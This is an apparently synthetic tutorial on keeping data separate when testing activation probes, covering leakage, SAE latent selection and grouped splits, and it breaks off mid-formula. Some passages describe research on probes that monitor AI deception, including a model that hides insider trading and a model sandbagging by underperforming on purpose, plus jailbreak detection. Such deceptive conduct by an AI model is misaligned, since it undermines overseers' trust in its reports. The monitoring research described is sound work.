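# Keeping data separate when testing probes: basis, training, selection, calibration and test sets, and how leakage between them distorts results

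## What a probe's test score measures, and the five jobs its data do

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to learn whether that activity carries some property of the input, such as the truth of a sentence. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained and tested. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points inside a model, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. A probe is scored on labelled examples, and how far the score can be trusted depends on which examples researchers used to build the probe and which they used to test it. If they used the same or closely related examples for both, the score is usually too high.

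### Activations, probes and bases

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector therefore computes 320 activations for a ten-token sentence, and researchers rarely keep them all. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) kept the last token's activation at each layer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations across the layers, after probes on this average did best on validation data.

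A linear probe turns an activation *a* into a score by multiplying each coordinate by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant: s(a) = w·a + b. Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate examples with the property (positives) from examples without it (negatives). The standard method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and picks the weights that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

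Such a probe measures how accessible information is, not whether it is present. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the input than its predecessor. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer in their table. The deeper layers had rearranged the information into a form that a linear rule could use. BlueDot, which offers introductory courses on AI, points out that a good score also doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

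Researchers often report a probe's quality as an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for truth gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples. Using the probe to flag examples also requires a threshold, the score above which it flags them. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative examples that score above the threshold.

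The basis is the set of coordinates in which researchers describe activations before probing them. Researchers sometimes use the raw coordinates, but more often they at least standardise them by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis replaces the coordinates with new directions, ordered by how much a sample of activations varies along them, so that researchers can keep the first fifty, for example, and drop the rest. A whitening transform rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each coordinate of that dictionary is called a latent. A probe can use any of these bases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026),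 the plain linear probe weights the raw coordinates, while the SAE probe weights a small subset of the latents.

Some bases need no data. Alain and Bengio had to shrink the early layers of Inception v3, another image network, because with a few million features per layer, a single probe would have taken up several gigabytes. They suggested, among other options, keeping a random subset of the features or averaging over regions of the image, neither of which requires examples. They also considered a learned projection, which does. When a mean, a direction or a dictionary comes from data, the examples used to produce it form a basis set, which is part of the evaluation even if nobody lists it.

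### One evaluation, from text to score

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model with 32 layers represents the truth of short statements. They have 1,200 statements about 300 people, two true and two false for each person. For Marie Curie, the true statements might say that she was born in Warsaw and won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the false ones that she was born in Vienna and won a Nobel Prize in Literature. This example is invented, but real studies come close to it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted logistic regressions to the last-token activations of 1,600 statements, 400 from each of four datasets, at every layer at least 40% of the way into the model.

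One reasonable allocation of the 1,200 statements looks like this.

| Job | Examples | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | 180 people, 720 statements | Mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, at each layer |
| Training | The same 720 statements | Weights and constant of 32 probes, one per layer |
| Selection | 40 people, 160 statements | Which of the 32 probes to keep |
| Calibration | 40 people, 160 statements | The score above which the probe calls a statement true |
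| Test | 40 people, 160 statements | Nothing; they measure the finished procedure |

The researchers first run all 1,200 statements through the model and store the last token's activation at each layer. They can include the test statements because the model is fixed and nothing is fitted to them at this point.

Fitting the basis is the first step that learns from data, though this is easy to overlook because it typically uses activations without labels. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) states that the mean and variance used for standardising come only from the training split. The basis set and the training set can be the same examples, as they are in the table, since neither is used to measure the probe's performance.

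Training then produces 32 probes, and the researchers use the selection set to choose one. They compute each probe's AUROC on 160 statements not used in fitting and keep the layer with the highest value. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* chose a layer this way, using a development set. A selection set can also be used to choose other settings. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* used one to choose the strength of the penalty on the weights from five candidates between 10 and 100,000. Most papers call this set the validation or development set, but data published under that name may be used for something else. For one benchmark, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* trained its probes on all 1,531 examples of the benchmark's validation set.

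The researchers use the calibration set to choose the threshold. For an FPR of 5%, they place it where 4 of the set's 80 false statements score higher. In machine learning, "calibration" also means correcting a classifier's probabilities until they match observed frequencies, and that correction needs its own data for the same reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial data, reserved 400 examples solely for this correction and computed all reported metrics on a separate test set.

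Finally, the researchers freeze the basis, weights, layer and threshold, test the probe on the remaining 160 statements and report the results. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) evaluates its selected probe on the test data once. The paper also describes picking a layer by its test results, but rejects this as a way of selecting a model because it uses information from the held-out test set.

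### The condition for an honest score

The reported score can be trusted only if the basis, the probe, the chosen variant and the threshold were all fixed using data independent of the test set, and if the test examples relate to the training data as future inputs will. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan list violations of both conditions among the main kinds of error in scientific work that uses machine learning. The violation of the first condition is a lack of clean separation between training and test sets, and that of the second is a test set not drawn from the distribution the scientific claim is about. Their May 2024 table compiles surveys from 30 fields that together found errors of this kind in 648 papers.

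A few lines show why the condition suffices. Let *D* be all the data that shaped the procedure, and *g* the frozen procedure that came out of it. Let L(g, z) be the loss on an example *z*, for instance 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The true error is the expected loss on a future input *Z*:

R(g) = E[L(g, Z)]

The test score is the average loss over the *n* test examples:

T = (1/n) · [L(g, z₁) + … + L(g, zₙ)]

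Given *D*, *g* is a fixed function. If each test example is still drawn from the distribution of future inputs when we condition on *D*, then each term has expectation R(g). Their average does too, so E[T | D] = R(g) and the score is unbiased. The probe need not be good or linear, and the test set need not be large. The same argument applies to the AUROC, which averages over pairs of a true and a false statement, with one small exception in the running example: 160 of the 6,400 test pairs join two statements about the same person, and these may not behave like random pairs.

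An unbiased test score can still be imprecise. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error on 160 independent statements is about 2.4 percentage points. But these statements come four to a person, and if the probe always got all four right or all four wrong, the standard error would be 4.7 points, as for 40 independent examples. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical and applied researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make the stricter count the rule, so 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 subjects count as 30 independent units for any claim about new subjects.

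When an example does two jobs, it can no longer be treated as an ordinary draw given *D*. If a test statement was also in the training set, it is already known given *D*, and training has determined the loss on it. With 720 training statements and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe without a penalty can in general fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on those statements would carry no information about truth. Alain and Bengio warn of this case and recommend using fewer features partly to avoid it. The layer-selection rule in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* has a mild form of the problem, because it keeps layers whose AUROC on their own training data reaches 0.95. The paper acknowledges this and reports a held-out check of the layers it kept.

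Other overlaps break the same step in different ways. If the test set is used to pick the layer, each layer's own score is still unbiased, but the winning layer is chosen partly because it happened to do well on these 160 statements. The amount by which its score exceeds its true performance is called selection optimism. If the test set is used to set the threshold, the FPR on it is 5% by construction and doesn't measure the FPR on the next batch. The effect of including test activations in the basis is harder to judge in advance, since computing a basis usually involves no labels. A test statement can also be new to every step and still fail the condition, if the training set holds three other statements about the same person while future statements will be about people not in the training set. The table avoids this by dividing people rather than statements. The four statements about one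 person form a group, meaning a set of examples derived from one item, and a split that keeps every group whole is a grouped split. When data are too scarce for separate sets, nested cross-validation uses different examples as test data in turn and repeats every choice each time, using only the training data for that round.

Leakage is the common name for any route by which information about the test set reaches a choice made before testing, or by which test examples are more closely tied to the training data than future inputs will be. Both the term and the practice of dividing data are older than probes. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe a simple split into a training set and a test set, both random samples of the same population. Neural-network textbooks of the mid-1990s had already added a third set, because choosing the network with the lowest error on the second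 set can overfit that set. Kohavi, Brodley and colleagues (2000), in *KDD-Cup 2000 Organizers' Report*, advised future organisers of data-mining contests to look for "leaks", attributes that reveal the answer because they arise later in data collection. Entrants in their own contest had to predict whether a visitor to a web shop would view another page. The stored length of each visit would have revealed the answer, so the organisers recomputed it after cutting the visits short. They also split training from test data by date. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, later defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available. The journal version (2012) proposes a "learn-predict separation" to prevent it.

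### New examples and new sources

The researcher must decide which inputs the phrase "as future inputs will" refers to. A probe's score may measure how well the probe does on new examples from the same source, or on new sources. A source is whatever produced a batch of examples, such as a dataset, a set of sentence templates, a corpus or a team of writers. The 1,200 statements come from one source, with one list of people and one set of sentence patterns. The split in the table is clean for measuring how well the probe does on new statements of the same kind about people not on the list.

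The same split leaks if the claim is about chemistry statements or newspaper sentences, because every test statement shares its sentence patterns and subject matter with the training set. A probe that relies on some quirk of those patterns will score high on this test but not elsewhere. Answering the second question requires test data from a source that was not used for any of the earlier jobs. Baygin and colleagues argue similarly that data pooled from several hospitals can support a claim about a new hospital only if the split holds out whole hospitals. They add that repeating the wrong split many times does not help, because the repetitions give consistent estimates of the wrong quantity.

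Even within a single study, a split that suits one of the two questions may not suit the other. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* uses one grouped split both to test probes within a language and to transfer them to another. Each group is defined by a document's language and its search query together, so within one language no query appears in both the training and test sets. If the same queries recur across languages, though, that rule alone would not stop a query from training a probe in one language and testing it in another. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) examines how a change of source can affect probes. The researchers fitted five kinds of probe to three models to predict the proficiency level of language learners' essays, and reported that the probes failed to generalize across corpora.

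A test score can be useful even if it doesn't measure how well a probe handles unseen sentences or concepts, as long as the report says so. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests nine-way probes on each fifth of the data in turn. It states that sentences and concepts can recur across the fifths, and that the scores therefore don't measure performance on unseen ones. A separate experiment in the same paper uses training and test sentences from disjoint pools.

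## Fitting the basis without the test examples

The researchers in the running example computed each coordinate's mean and standard deviation from 720 statements, although they had stored activations for all 1,200. Using all of them would have been easier, but it can distort the results, especially if the method uses labels. Centring, rescaling, principal component analysis, whitening and SAE training use only activations, and many researchers think it safe to run them on all the data. The resulting error is often small, but it can be large, and it can make the probe look better or worse than it is. Other methods use labels, such as keeping only the latents that differ most between true and false statements. If researchers choose those latents using all the data, a probe can look nearly perfect even when the activations contain no information about the labels.

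### Bases fitted without labels

A standard textbook supports the belief that label-free steps are safe to run on the whole dataset. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie and colleagues let researchers pick the 1,000 highest-variance predictors across all samples before cross-validation starts, because the filter ignores the class labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) quote this passage in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*. They also reviewed 20 papers with cross-validated predictions published in *Science* over a year and a half. In seven of them, the researchers had first run a label-free step on the entire dataset.

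Moscovich and Rosset object that hiding the labels isn't enough, because a validation example used to fit the transformation generally doesn't have the same distribution, once transformed, as a new input. They define the bias as the expected error on validation examples minus the expected error of the same predictor, with the same transformation, on new data. Validation therefore overestimates the error on new data when the bias is positive and underestimates it when the bias is negative. They found both positive and negative biases in the three common procedures they studied.

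The easiest case to follow is the grouping of rare categories. Each example belongs to one of C equally common categories, and the task is to predict a number that depends on the category. The category means vary around 0 with variance 1, and each observed number is its category's mean plus noise with variance σ². The dataset has *n* training examples and one validation example. Researchers merge all categories that appear fewer than twice in the whole dataset into a single "rare" class, for which they predict 0. For any other category, they predict the average of its training examples.

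Now take a category with exactly one training example. If the validation example belongs to it, the category has two examples and survives. The prediction is then the single noisy training value, whose squared distance from the category's mean averages σ². If a new input belongs to the category and the validation example doesn't, the count stays at one, the category is merged, and the prediction of 0 has an average squared distance of 1 from the mean. In every other case, the validation example and the new input get the same treatment. Moscovich and Rosset's expressions for this case therefore reduce to:

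bias = (σ² − 1) · (n/C) · (1 − 1/C)ⁿ

Without noise, the bias is negative, meaning that validation underestimates the error on new inputs. With 20 categories and 20 training examples, the average squared error is 0.36 on the validation example and 0.72 on new inputs. Once the noise variance exceeds 1, keeping a category based on one noisy value is worse than merging it, and validation overestimates the error. Moscovich and Rosset also simulated a cutoff of four appearances, where the sign of the bias depended on both the noise and the size of the validation set.

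Their main example is closer to work with activations, because it has more features than examples. Each simulated example has 100 or 1,000 features, four of them on a larger scale than the rest, and the outcome is a weighted sum of all of them. The procedure computes each feature's variance over the training and validation examples together, keeps the eight features with the highest variance, and then fits a linear regression to the training examples. Averaged over a million runs, the validation error was higher than the true error in every setting they simulated. With 100 heavy-tailed features and 20 to 25 training examples, the gap was large enough to mislead a researcher choosing between models, because the regression did worse than always predicting zero on the validation data but better on new data.

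They explain this with a simpler case, in which the procedure keeps one feature and there is one validation example. All features have variance 1. A feature wins partly because the validation example has an extreme value on it. The slope for that feature is wrong, because the regression attributes to it some of the influence of the *p* − 1 discarded features, and an extreme value magnifies the error. There is also an opposing effect. An example that is extreme on the chosen feature tends to be less extreme on the discarded ones, which account for the part of the outcome that the regression can't predict. The formula for the bias combines the two effects:

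bias = E[(A − 1)(x² − 1)]

Here *x* is the validation example's value on the chosen feature, and x² averages more than 1 because of the selection. *A*, the squared error in the slope, is on the order of (p − 1)/n. With far more features than examples, *A* is well above 1 and validation overestimates the error. The bias changes sign when there are far more examples than features, because *A* drops below 1, but x² then averages barely more than 1, so the bias is close to zero.

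Rescaling, the third procedure, is the one that probe researchers use most. Moscovich and Rosset divided each feature by its root mean square over all examples and then fitted a Lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights. A large value of a feature in the validation example increases the feature's estimated scale, which shrinks its rescaled values. The penalty then moves the feature's weight closer to zero, so the error in the weights is largest for the features that most affect the prediction for that example. They proved that validation overestimates the error on average for a simplified, noiseless Lasso. In simulations of the full Lasso, validation overestimated the error at every sample size with five features, but not with 10,000.

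In all three examples, the bias vanishes as the number of examples grows with everything else fixed. In the simplified variance filter, it grows roughly as p/n when the number of features rises but the training set stays the same size. Changing the size of the validation set doesn't remove the bias, which was similar whether one example or half the data was held out. The bias isn't guaranteed to vanish for every label-free step. Moscovich and Rosset construct a transformation that leaves every example in the dataset unchanged and maps all other inputs to a single point. A regression can then have zero validation error and be useless on new data, however many examples there are. They expect the bias to vanish for ordinary steps that converge to a fixed transformation as the dataset grows, provided that small changes in the data don't change the predictor much.

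### The size of the effect for probes

Errors in centring and rescaling have little effect on a linear probe. After any shift or rescaling of the coordinates, a probe w·a + b can give the same scores with different weights and a different constant. Logistic regression without a penalty therefore finds the same best scores whichever examples supplied the mean and standard deviation. With a penalty, the choice of examples matters, because a coordinate's scale determines how heavily its weight is penalised. In the running example this effect should be tiny. Adding the 160 test statements to the 720 training statements would typically move a coordinate's mean by 1.6% of its standard deviation, if the statements were independent.

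Principal component analysis discards directions in the data, and a probe can't recover the information they held. Moscovich and Rosset describe a study by Hornung and colleagues (2015) of gene microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. In that study, computing principal components on the entire dataset made the cross-validated error too low, whereas a multi-step normalisation did no substantial harm.

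Repeating the test in the raw coordinates, which need no basis set, can bound how much fitting the basis on test examples affects a probe's score. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones. For each combination of dataset, model and input format, they applied a single 64-component projection to all examples. The smaller dataset has only 971 examples, 484 of them in the test set. For probes that use the difference between the two class means as their direction, the AUROC in the 64 components and in the full space differed by less than one percentage point. Even if test examples were used to fit the components, they can't have raised these scores much, unless discarding the other directions lowered the scores by a similar amount. The comparison doesn't cover the study's logistic and hinge-loss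 probes, which had higher scores on one of the two datasets.

Whitening can do much more damage, since it depends on how every coordinate varies with every other. With 4,096 coordinates, there are about 8.4 million variances and covariances, and 1,200 statements are too few to determine them. Suppose the researchers whiten with all 1,200 statements, without dropping or smoothing any direction. Because there are fewer statements than coordinates, whitening gives every pair of different statements exactly the same inner product. The weights of a logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights are a weighted sum of the training activations, so every test statement gets the same score. The test AUROC is then 0.5 even if the probe would do well on new statements. Whitening can therefore hide a signal completely, even though it uses no labels. In practice, researchers keep fewer directions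 or smooth the covariance estimates, which weakens the effect.

These cases suggest comparing the number of quantities a step estimates with the amount of data it uses. Several hundred statements are enough to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and usually enough for a few dominant principal components. A full covariance matrix estimated from that many statements is unstable, as is any ranking of thousands of features based on a few dozen examples.

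Avoiding the problem entirely takes little effort. Moscovich and Rosset recommend treating every such step as part of training and repeating it for each split in cross-validation. The pipelines in scikit-learn, a common Python library, automate this. However, LIBSVM's developers recommended in their user guide scaling the entire dataset before splitting it, so following the instructions of a widely used package does not always keep the test set separate.

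### Bases chosen with labels

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents or more, and most have nothing to do with the property that a probe is meant to detect. Researchers therefore usually keep a small number of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of 113 datasets, used the most common kind of rule. For each latent *i* they computed the gap between its average value on positive examples and its average value on negative ones:

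gap(i) = | mean of latent i over positives − mean of latent i over negatives |

They kept the *k* latents with the largest gaps, with *k* set to 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the 20 latents with the highest mutual information with the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Both teams selected latents using only the training examples.

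They were right to do so, because choosing latents this way is part of training the probe. Dropping a latent fixes its weight at zero, so picking 16 latents out of 16,384 uses the labels to set 16,368 of the weights. The signed difference between the class means is itself a probe, and Yao and colleagues used it as the weight vector for their simplest probes. A researcher who ranks latents on the whole dataset and splits it afterwards has done most of the training on data that includes the test set.

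A calculation on pure noise shows how much this can matter. A researcher has 100 examples, 50 labelled positive and 50 negative at random, and 16,384 latents whose values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. No latent carries any information about the labels, so every probe has a true AUROC of 0.5. The researcher picks the 16 latents with the largest gaps on all 100 examples, then fits a probe to 80 of the examples and keeps the other 20 for testing.

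For one latent, the difference between two averages of 50 values has a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. Choosing 16 latents out of 16,384 means taking the most extreme one in 1,024. About one in 1,024 values of a normal variable is more than 3.30 standard deviations from the mean in either direction, and the average distance of those values is 3.56 standard deviations. The chosen latents therefore have an average gap of 3.56 × 0.2 ≈ 0.71. Since the split is random, the 20 held-out examples show on average the same gap in the same direction.

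Suppose a probe adds up the 16 latents, flipping the sign of those that are higher on negatives. The gaps add up to 16 × 0.71 ≈ 11.4, while the standard deviation of the sum within each class grows only to √16 = 4, so the two classes end up 11.4/4 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations apart. For two normal distributions with equal spread and means *d* standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is Φ(2.02) ≈ 0.98. A real probe has to learn its weights from the 80 training examples, which lowers the AUROC slightly. If it weights each latent by its class difference among those 80, the same approximation gives a "held-out" AUROC of about 0.97.

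More data reduce the error, but slowly, because the gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. For the plain sum of 16 latents:

| Examples | Average gap per chosen latent | Distance between classes for the sum | Apparent AUROC | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 2.85 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

Keeping more latents inflates the apparent result further. With 128 latents and 100 examples, the average gap falls to about 0.59, but the sum separates the classes by 6.7 standard deviations and the apparent AUROC exceeds 0.999. The latents of an actual SAE are zero on most inputs and often correlate with one another, so the exact figures would differ. The inflation requires only many candidates and few examples, not normally distributed latents.

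If the researcher instead chooses the 16 using only the 80 training examples, those 16 still show large differences there. On the other 20 examples, their expected difference is zero and the AUROC averages 0.5. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would have revealed the original mistake.

The problem became well known through gene-expression studies, which may measure thousands of genes in only a few dozen patients. Moscovich and Rosset call it a well-known pitfall that researchers still fall into, and cite Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) and Simon and colleagues (2003) for the warning that selecting features on an entire dataset tends to find those that happen to work on the validation examples, which leads to optimistic estimates. Probe researchers who use a wide SAE likewise have far more candidate features than labelled examples.

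Choosing latents on all the data also biases comparisons between an SAE probe and a probe on raw coordinates. It would raise the SAE probe's score but not the other's, because the raw-coordinate probe has no selection step that could leak test data. A smaller bias arises if researchers choose latents on the training and selection sets together, then use the selection set to decide between the SAE and the raw coordinates. The chosen probe's test score would still be unbiased, but they might have chosen the worse probe.

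One safeguard is to fit the basis on an entirely different dataset. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of multilingual models that shares only its main title with the geospatial paper mentioned earlier, took this approach. It tested whether a probe could still identify the language of a mathematics problem after removing the directions in which activations change when the same problem appears in another language. Both of its methods for finding these directions use the language of each text or the pairing of translations, so the bases are chosen with labels. The researchers fitted them to 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset in eleven languages, but trained and tested the probes only on MGSM, a separate set of 250 problems. Each of five rounds used 200 problems for training and 50 for testing, with all eleven versions of a problem kept on the same side of the split.

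After removal, newly trained probes still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy in every setting. Leakage in this design would tend to have the unusual effect of making the removal look more thorough than it was, because directions fitted to the test problems would also capture chance differences between languages in those problems.

### Finding a latent and testing it on the same examples

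Researchers also use SAEs to discover what a network represents. They look at the inputs on which a latent is most active, describe what those inputs have in common, and then test the description or the latent's effect on the network. The inputs they used to write the description are a kind of training set for it, even when no one fits any weights.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the SAE without the test photographs, but then used those photographs both to choose latents and to test them. He split 10,000 aircraft photographs 80/10/10, trained an image classifier to recognise 70 aircraft families, and trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on activations from the training photographs only. He then ran the test photographs through the SAE, each divided into 49 patches, and saved the 50 patches on which each latent was most active.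 From the 100 latents with the strongest responses, he selected eight that were easy to interpret, such as one for landing gear and one for the struts between a biplane's wings. He ran the ablation experiments on the same 50 patches per latent, either blurring part of the image or switching off the latent.

Blurring the patch and its neighbours lowered the classifier's score for the correct family by an average of 4.50 and changed the predicted family in 22.0% of cases. Blurring a random region of the same photograph lowered the score by an average of 1.07 and changed the prediction in 4.5% of cases. Switching off the latent everywhere in the image lowered the score by only 0.10 and never changed the prediction.

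This overlap is milder than in the noise example, because Sharma didn't select latents or patches by how much blurring them would affect the classifier. The results are good evidence that those regions matter to the classifier in those photographs, but weaker evidence about the latents in general, because the 50 patches are extreme cases and the effect may well be smaller on typical patches where the latent is active. The experiments also can't show that a latent labelled "landing gear" responds to landing gear in other photographs, because the label came from the patches used in the test. Saving the top patches from the validation photographs and running the ablations on the test photographs would have answered both questions without more data.

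Delisle and Tan used separate data for these jobs. They trained SAEs on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and set aside articles that the SAEs had not seen. They divided these into non-overlapping groups, including one for ranking latents by importance, one of about 500,000 tokens for writing descriptions of the latents, and one of the same size for testing the descriptions. One language model wrote each description from passages in which the latent was active, and a second model used the description to predict where the latent would be active in new passages. For the most important latents in one model, Pythia-1.4B, the predictions had an AUROC of just 0.551 with one pairing of describing and predicting models. Testing on the passages used to write the descriptions could have hidden this, because a description can fit those passages and no others. After Delisle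 and Tan changed how they trained the SAE, the AUROC rose to 0.732.

The multilingual study has this kind of overlap in a separate experiment on changing the model's behaviour. The researchers tried 37 ways of editing activations during text generation and found one that raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.62% to 64.22%. They used the same benchmark to choose that edit and to measure its effect, and they note that the gain needs confirmation on held-out data.

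### Pretrained autoencoders and data from the target domain

Most researchers download an SAE rather than train one. Its basis set is then a large body of text that someone else chose, usually similar to the language model's training data. Published benchmarks circulate on the web, so this text may well include the sentences a researcher later uses to test a probe. Researchers can rule this out only if they can search the text. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on a known collection of articles, so they could exclude those articles. The language model may also have been trained on the benchmark, but that is a separate problem that affects probes on raw coordinates too.

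A few benchmark sentences in an SAE's corpus probably do little harm, because SAE training uses no labels and the sentences are a minute fraction of the text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give some direct evidence in a post on negative results with SAEs. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tested them on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. In one experiment they added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times. This made no significant difference compared with the noise in SAE training.

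That result is reassuring, but it concerns only the probe's training prompts. The team did not report adding the test prompts to the mixture, which would test for leakage directly.

Adapting the SAEs to the task's general kind of text had a larger effect. The team had trained its original SAEs on ordinary pretraining text, but the task involved conversations with a chat model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. The domain of the basis set can therefore affect a result even if the set contains none of the test examples.

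Whether it is fair to adapt the basis to the test domain depends on what the score is meant to predict. A company that plans to monitor its own chat model has plenty of unlabelled conversations and can fine-tune an SAE on them before using the probe, so testing with the adapted SAE measures the performance the company can expect. But if the claim is that a probe works in domains no one has prepared for, this adaptation removes the difficulty the test was supposed to measure.

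Labels from the target domain leak much more information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes to detect deception in one setting, where a model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, and tested them in three others. In one of these, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In another, called sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks. They fitted the rescaling, 100 principal components and the probe's weights using only the role-playing data, and applied the rescaling and components unchanged to the other settings.

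They then tested whether some subset of the 100 components would transfer better than the full activations. A greedy search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target setting, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. To keep the final measurement separate, they searched on four-fifths of the target examples and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. They also tried a method that used no target data. They used a language model to describe what each component seemed to represent, based on the role-playing examples at its two extremes, and to rate how likely it was to help elsewhere. This left 19 components.

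| Choice of basis | Insider-trading report, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components rated by a language model, no target data | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The components scored on each test example were chosen without it, so the bottom row avoids the error in the noise calculation. It is a fair estimate for someone who has labelled examples from the target setting. It does not estimate how a probe trained on role-playing would do in a setting without labels, which is why Yoo and Skapars call it an upper bound on transfer. Someone with labels from the target setting could also train a probe directly on them, which gave 0.869 for sandbagging.

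The middle row is the relevant one for a monitor that has to work in an unfamiliar setting. The method in that row closes 78% of the gap between the full activations and the upper bound for the insider-trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. In the third setting, where the trader is asked to confirm that it used no inside information, the full activations already reached 0.874, which left too little room to compare the methods. The evidence comes from one model and one source dataset.

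## When training and test examples come from the same item

In the running example, the researchers kept all four statements about a person in the same set. If they had instead used a random fifth of the 1,200 statements as their test set, each of the other three statements about the person in a test statement would have had an 80% chance of being in the training set. For 99.2% of the test statements, the training set would have included at least one other statement about the same person.

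Such a division is called a row split because it assigns each row of the dataset separately. Most software splits data this way by default. Probe datasets are especially prone to this problem because researchers often create siblings on purpose. They pair a true statement with a false one about the same subject so that a probe can't infer the label from the topic, sample several answers to one question, or fill one template with many different names. These are good ways to build a dataset, but a row split can separate siblings that should stay in the same set.

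### How siblings affect a probe's score

Because the weights of a logistic regression with the usual penalty are a weighted sum of the training activations, the score of a test activation *a* is

s(a) = (1/λ) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(aᵢ · a) + b

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, yᵢ is 1 for a positive training example and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the fitted probe's probability that example *i* is positive. Each training example shifts the score towards its own label, by an amount that depends on how similar its activation is to *a* and how badly the probe fits that example. The activations for two statements about Marie Curie share whatever the network computes about her, so after centring, their inner product is typically larger than that of activations for two unrelated statements. Siblings therefore tend to shift the score more than other training examples do.

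The formula also implies that siblings should matter little if one direction separates true from false statements for everybody. The probe then fits most training examples well, so yᵢ − pᵢ is small for them and no single example contributes much. If there is no such direction, the probe can fit the training labels only by using what distinguishes one person from another. It can easily do this because it has 4,096 coordinates and only 960 training statements to fit.

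A probe that uses the difference between the class means gives every positive example the same weight, however badly the probe fits it. With 480 positive training statements, each one contributes 1/480 of the positive mean. Siblings still contribute to the score, but the probe can't put extra weight on the cases that the common direction gets wrong.

### Scores that are too high and scores below chance

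Siblings can raise or lower a test score, depending on their labels. Suppose researchers label each statement by whether the person it describes is still alive, so all four statements about a person have the same label. Suppose also that the activations identify the person but contain no other information about the label. With a row split, a probe that assigns each person the label of their training statements gets almost every test statement right, and its AUROC is practically 1. With whole people held out, the probe has no training labels for the people in the test set, so its AUROC is 0.5.

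Suppose the label is again truth, and each person has two true and two false statements. If a true statement about Marie Curie goes into the test set, one true and two false statements about her stay in training. If a false statement goes into the test set instead, two true and one false stay. A probe that has learned only how often each person's training statements are true will therefore give the true test statement a score of 1/3 and the false one a score of 2/3. When researchers hold out one statement at a time, this probe scores every false statement above every true one, so the AUROC is 0.

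Holding out a random fifth of the rows gives a slightly less extreme result, because some people have two or more statements in the test set. If the probe scores each test statement by the fraction of that person's training statements that are true, the expected AUROC is about 0.09. The activations in this example contain no information about truth, so the AUROC should be 0.5, as it would be with a split by person.

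For a balanced group of *m* examples, half of them positive, removing one positive leaves a share of positives of

(m/2 − 1)/(m − 1)

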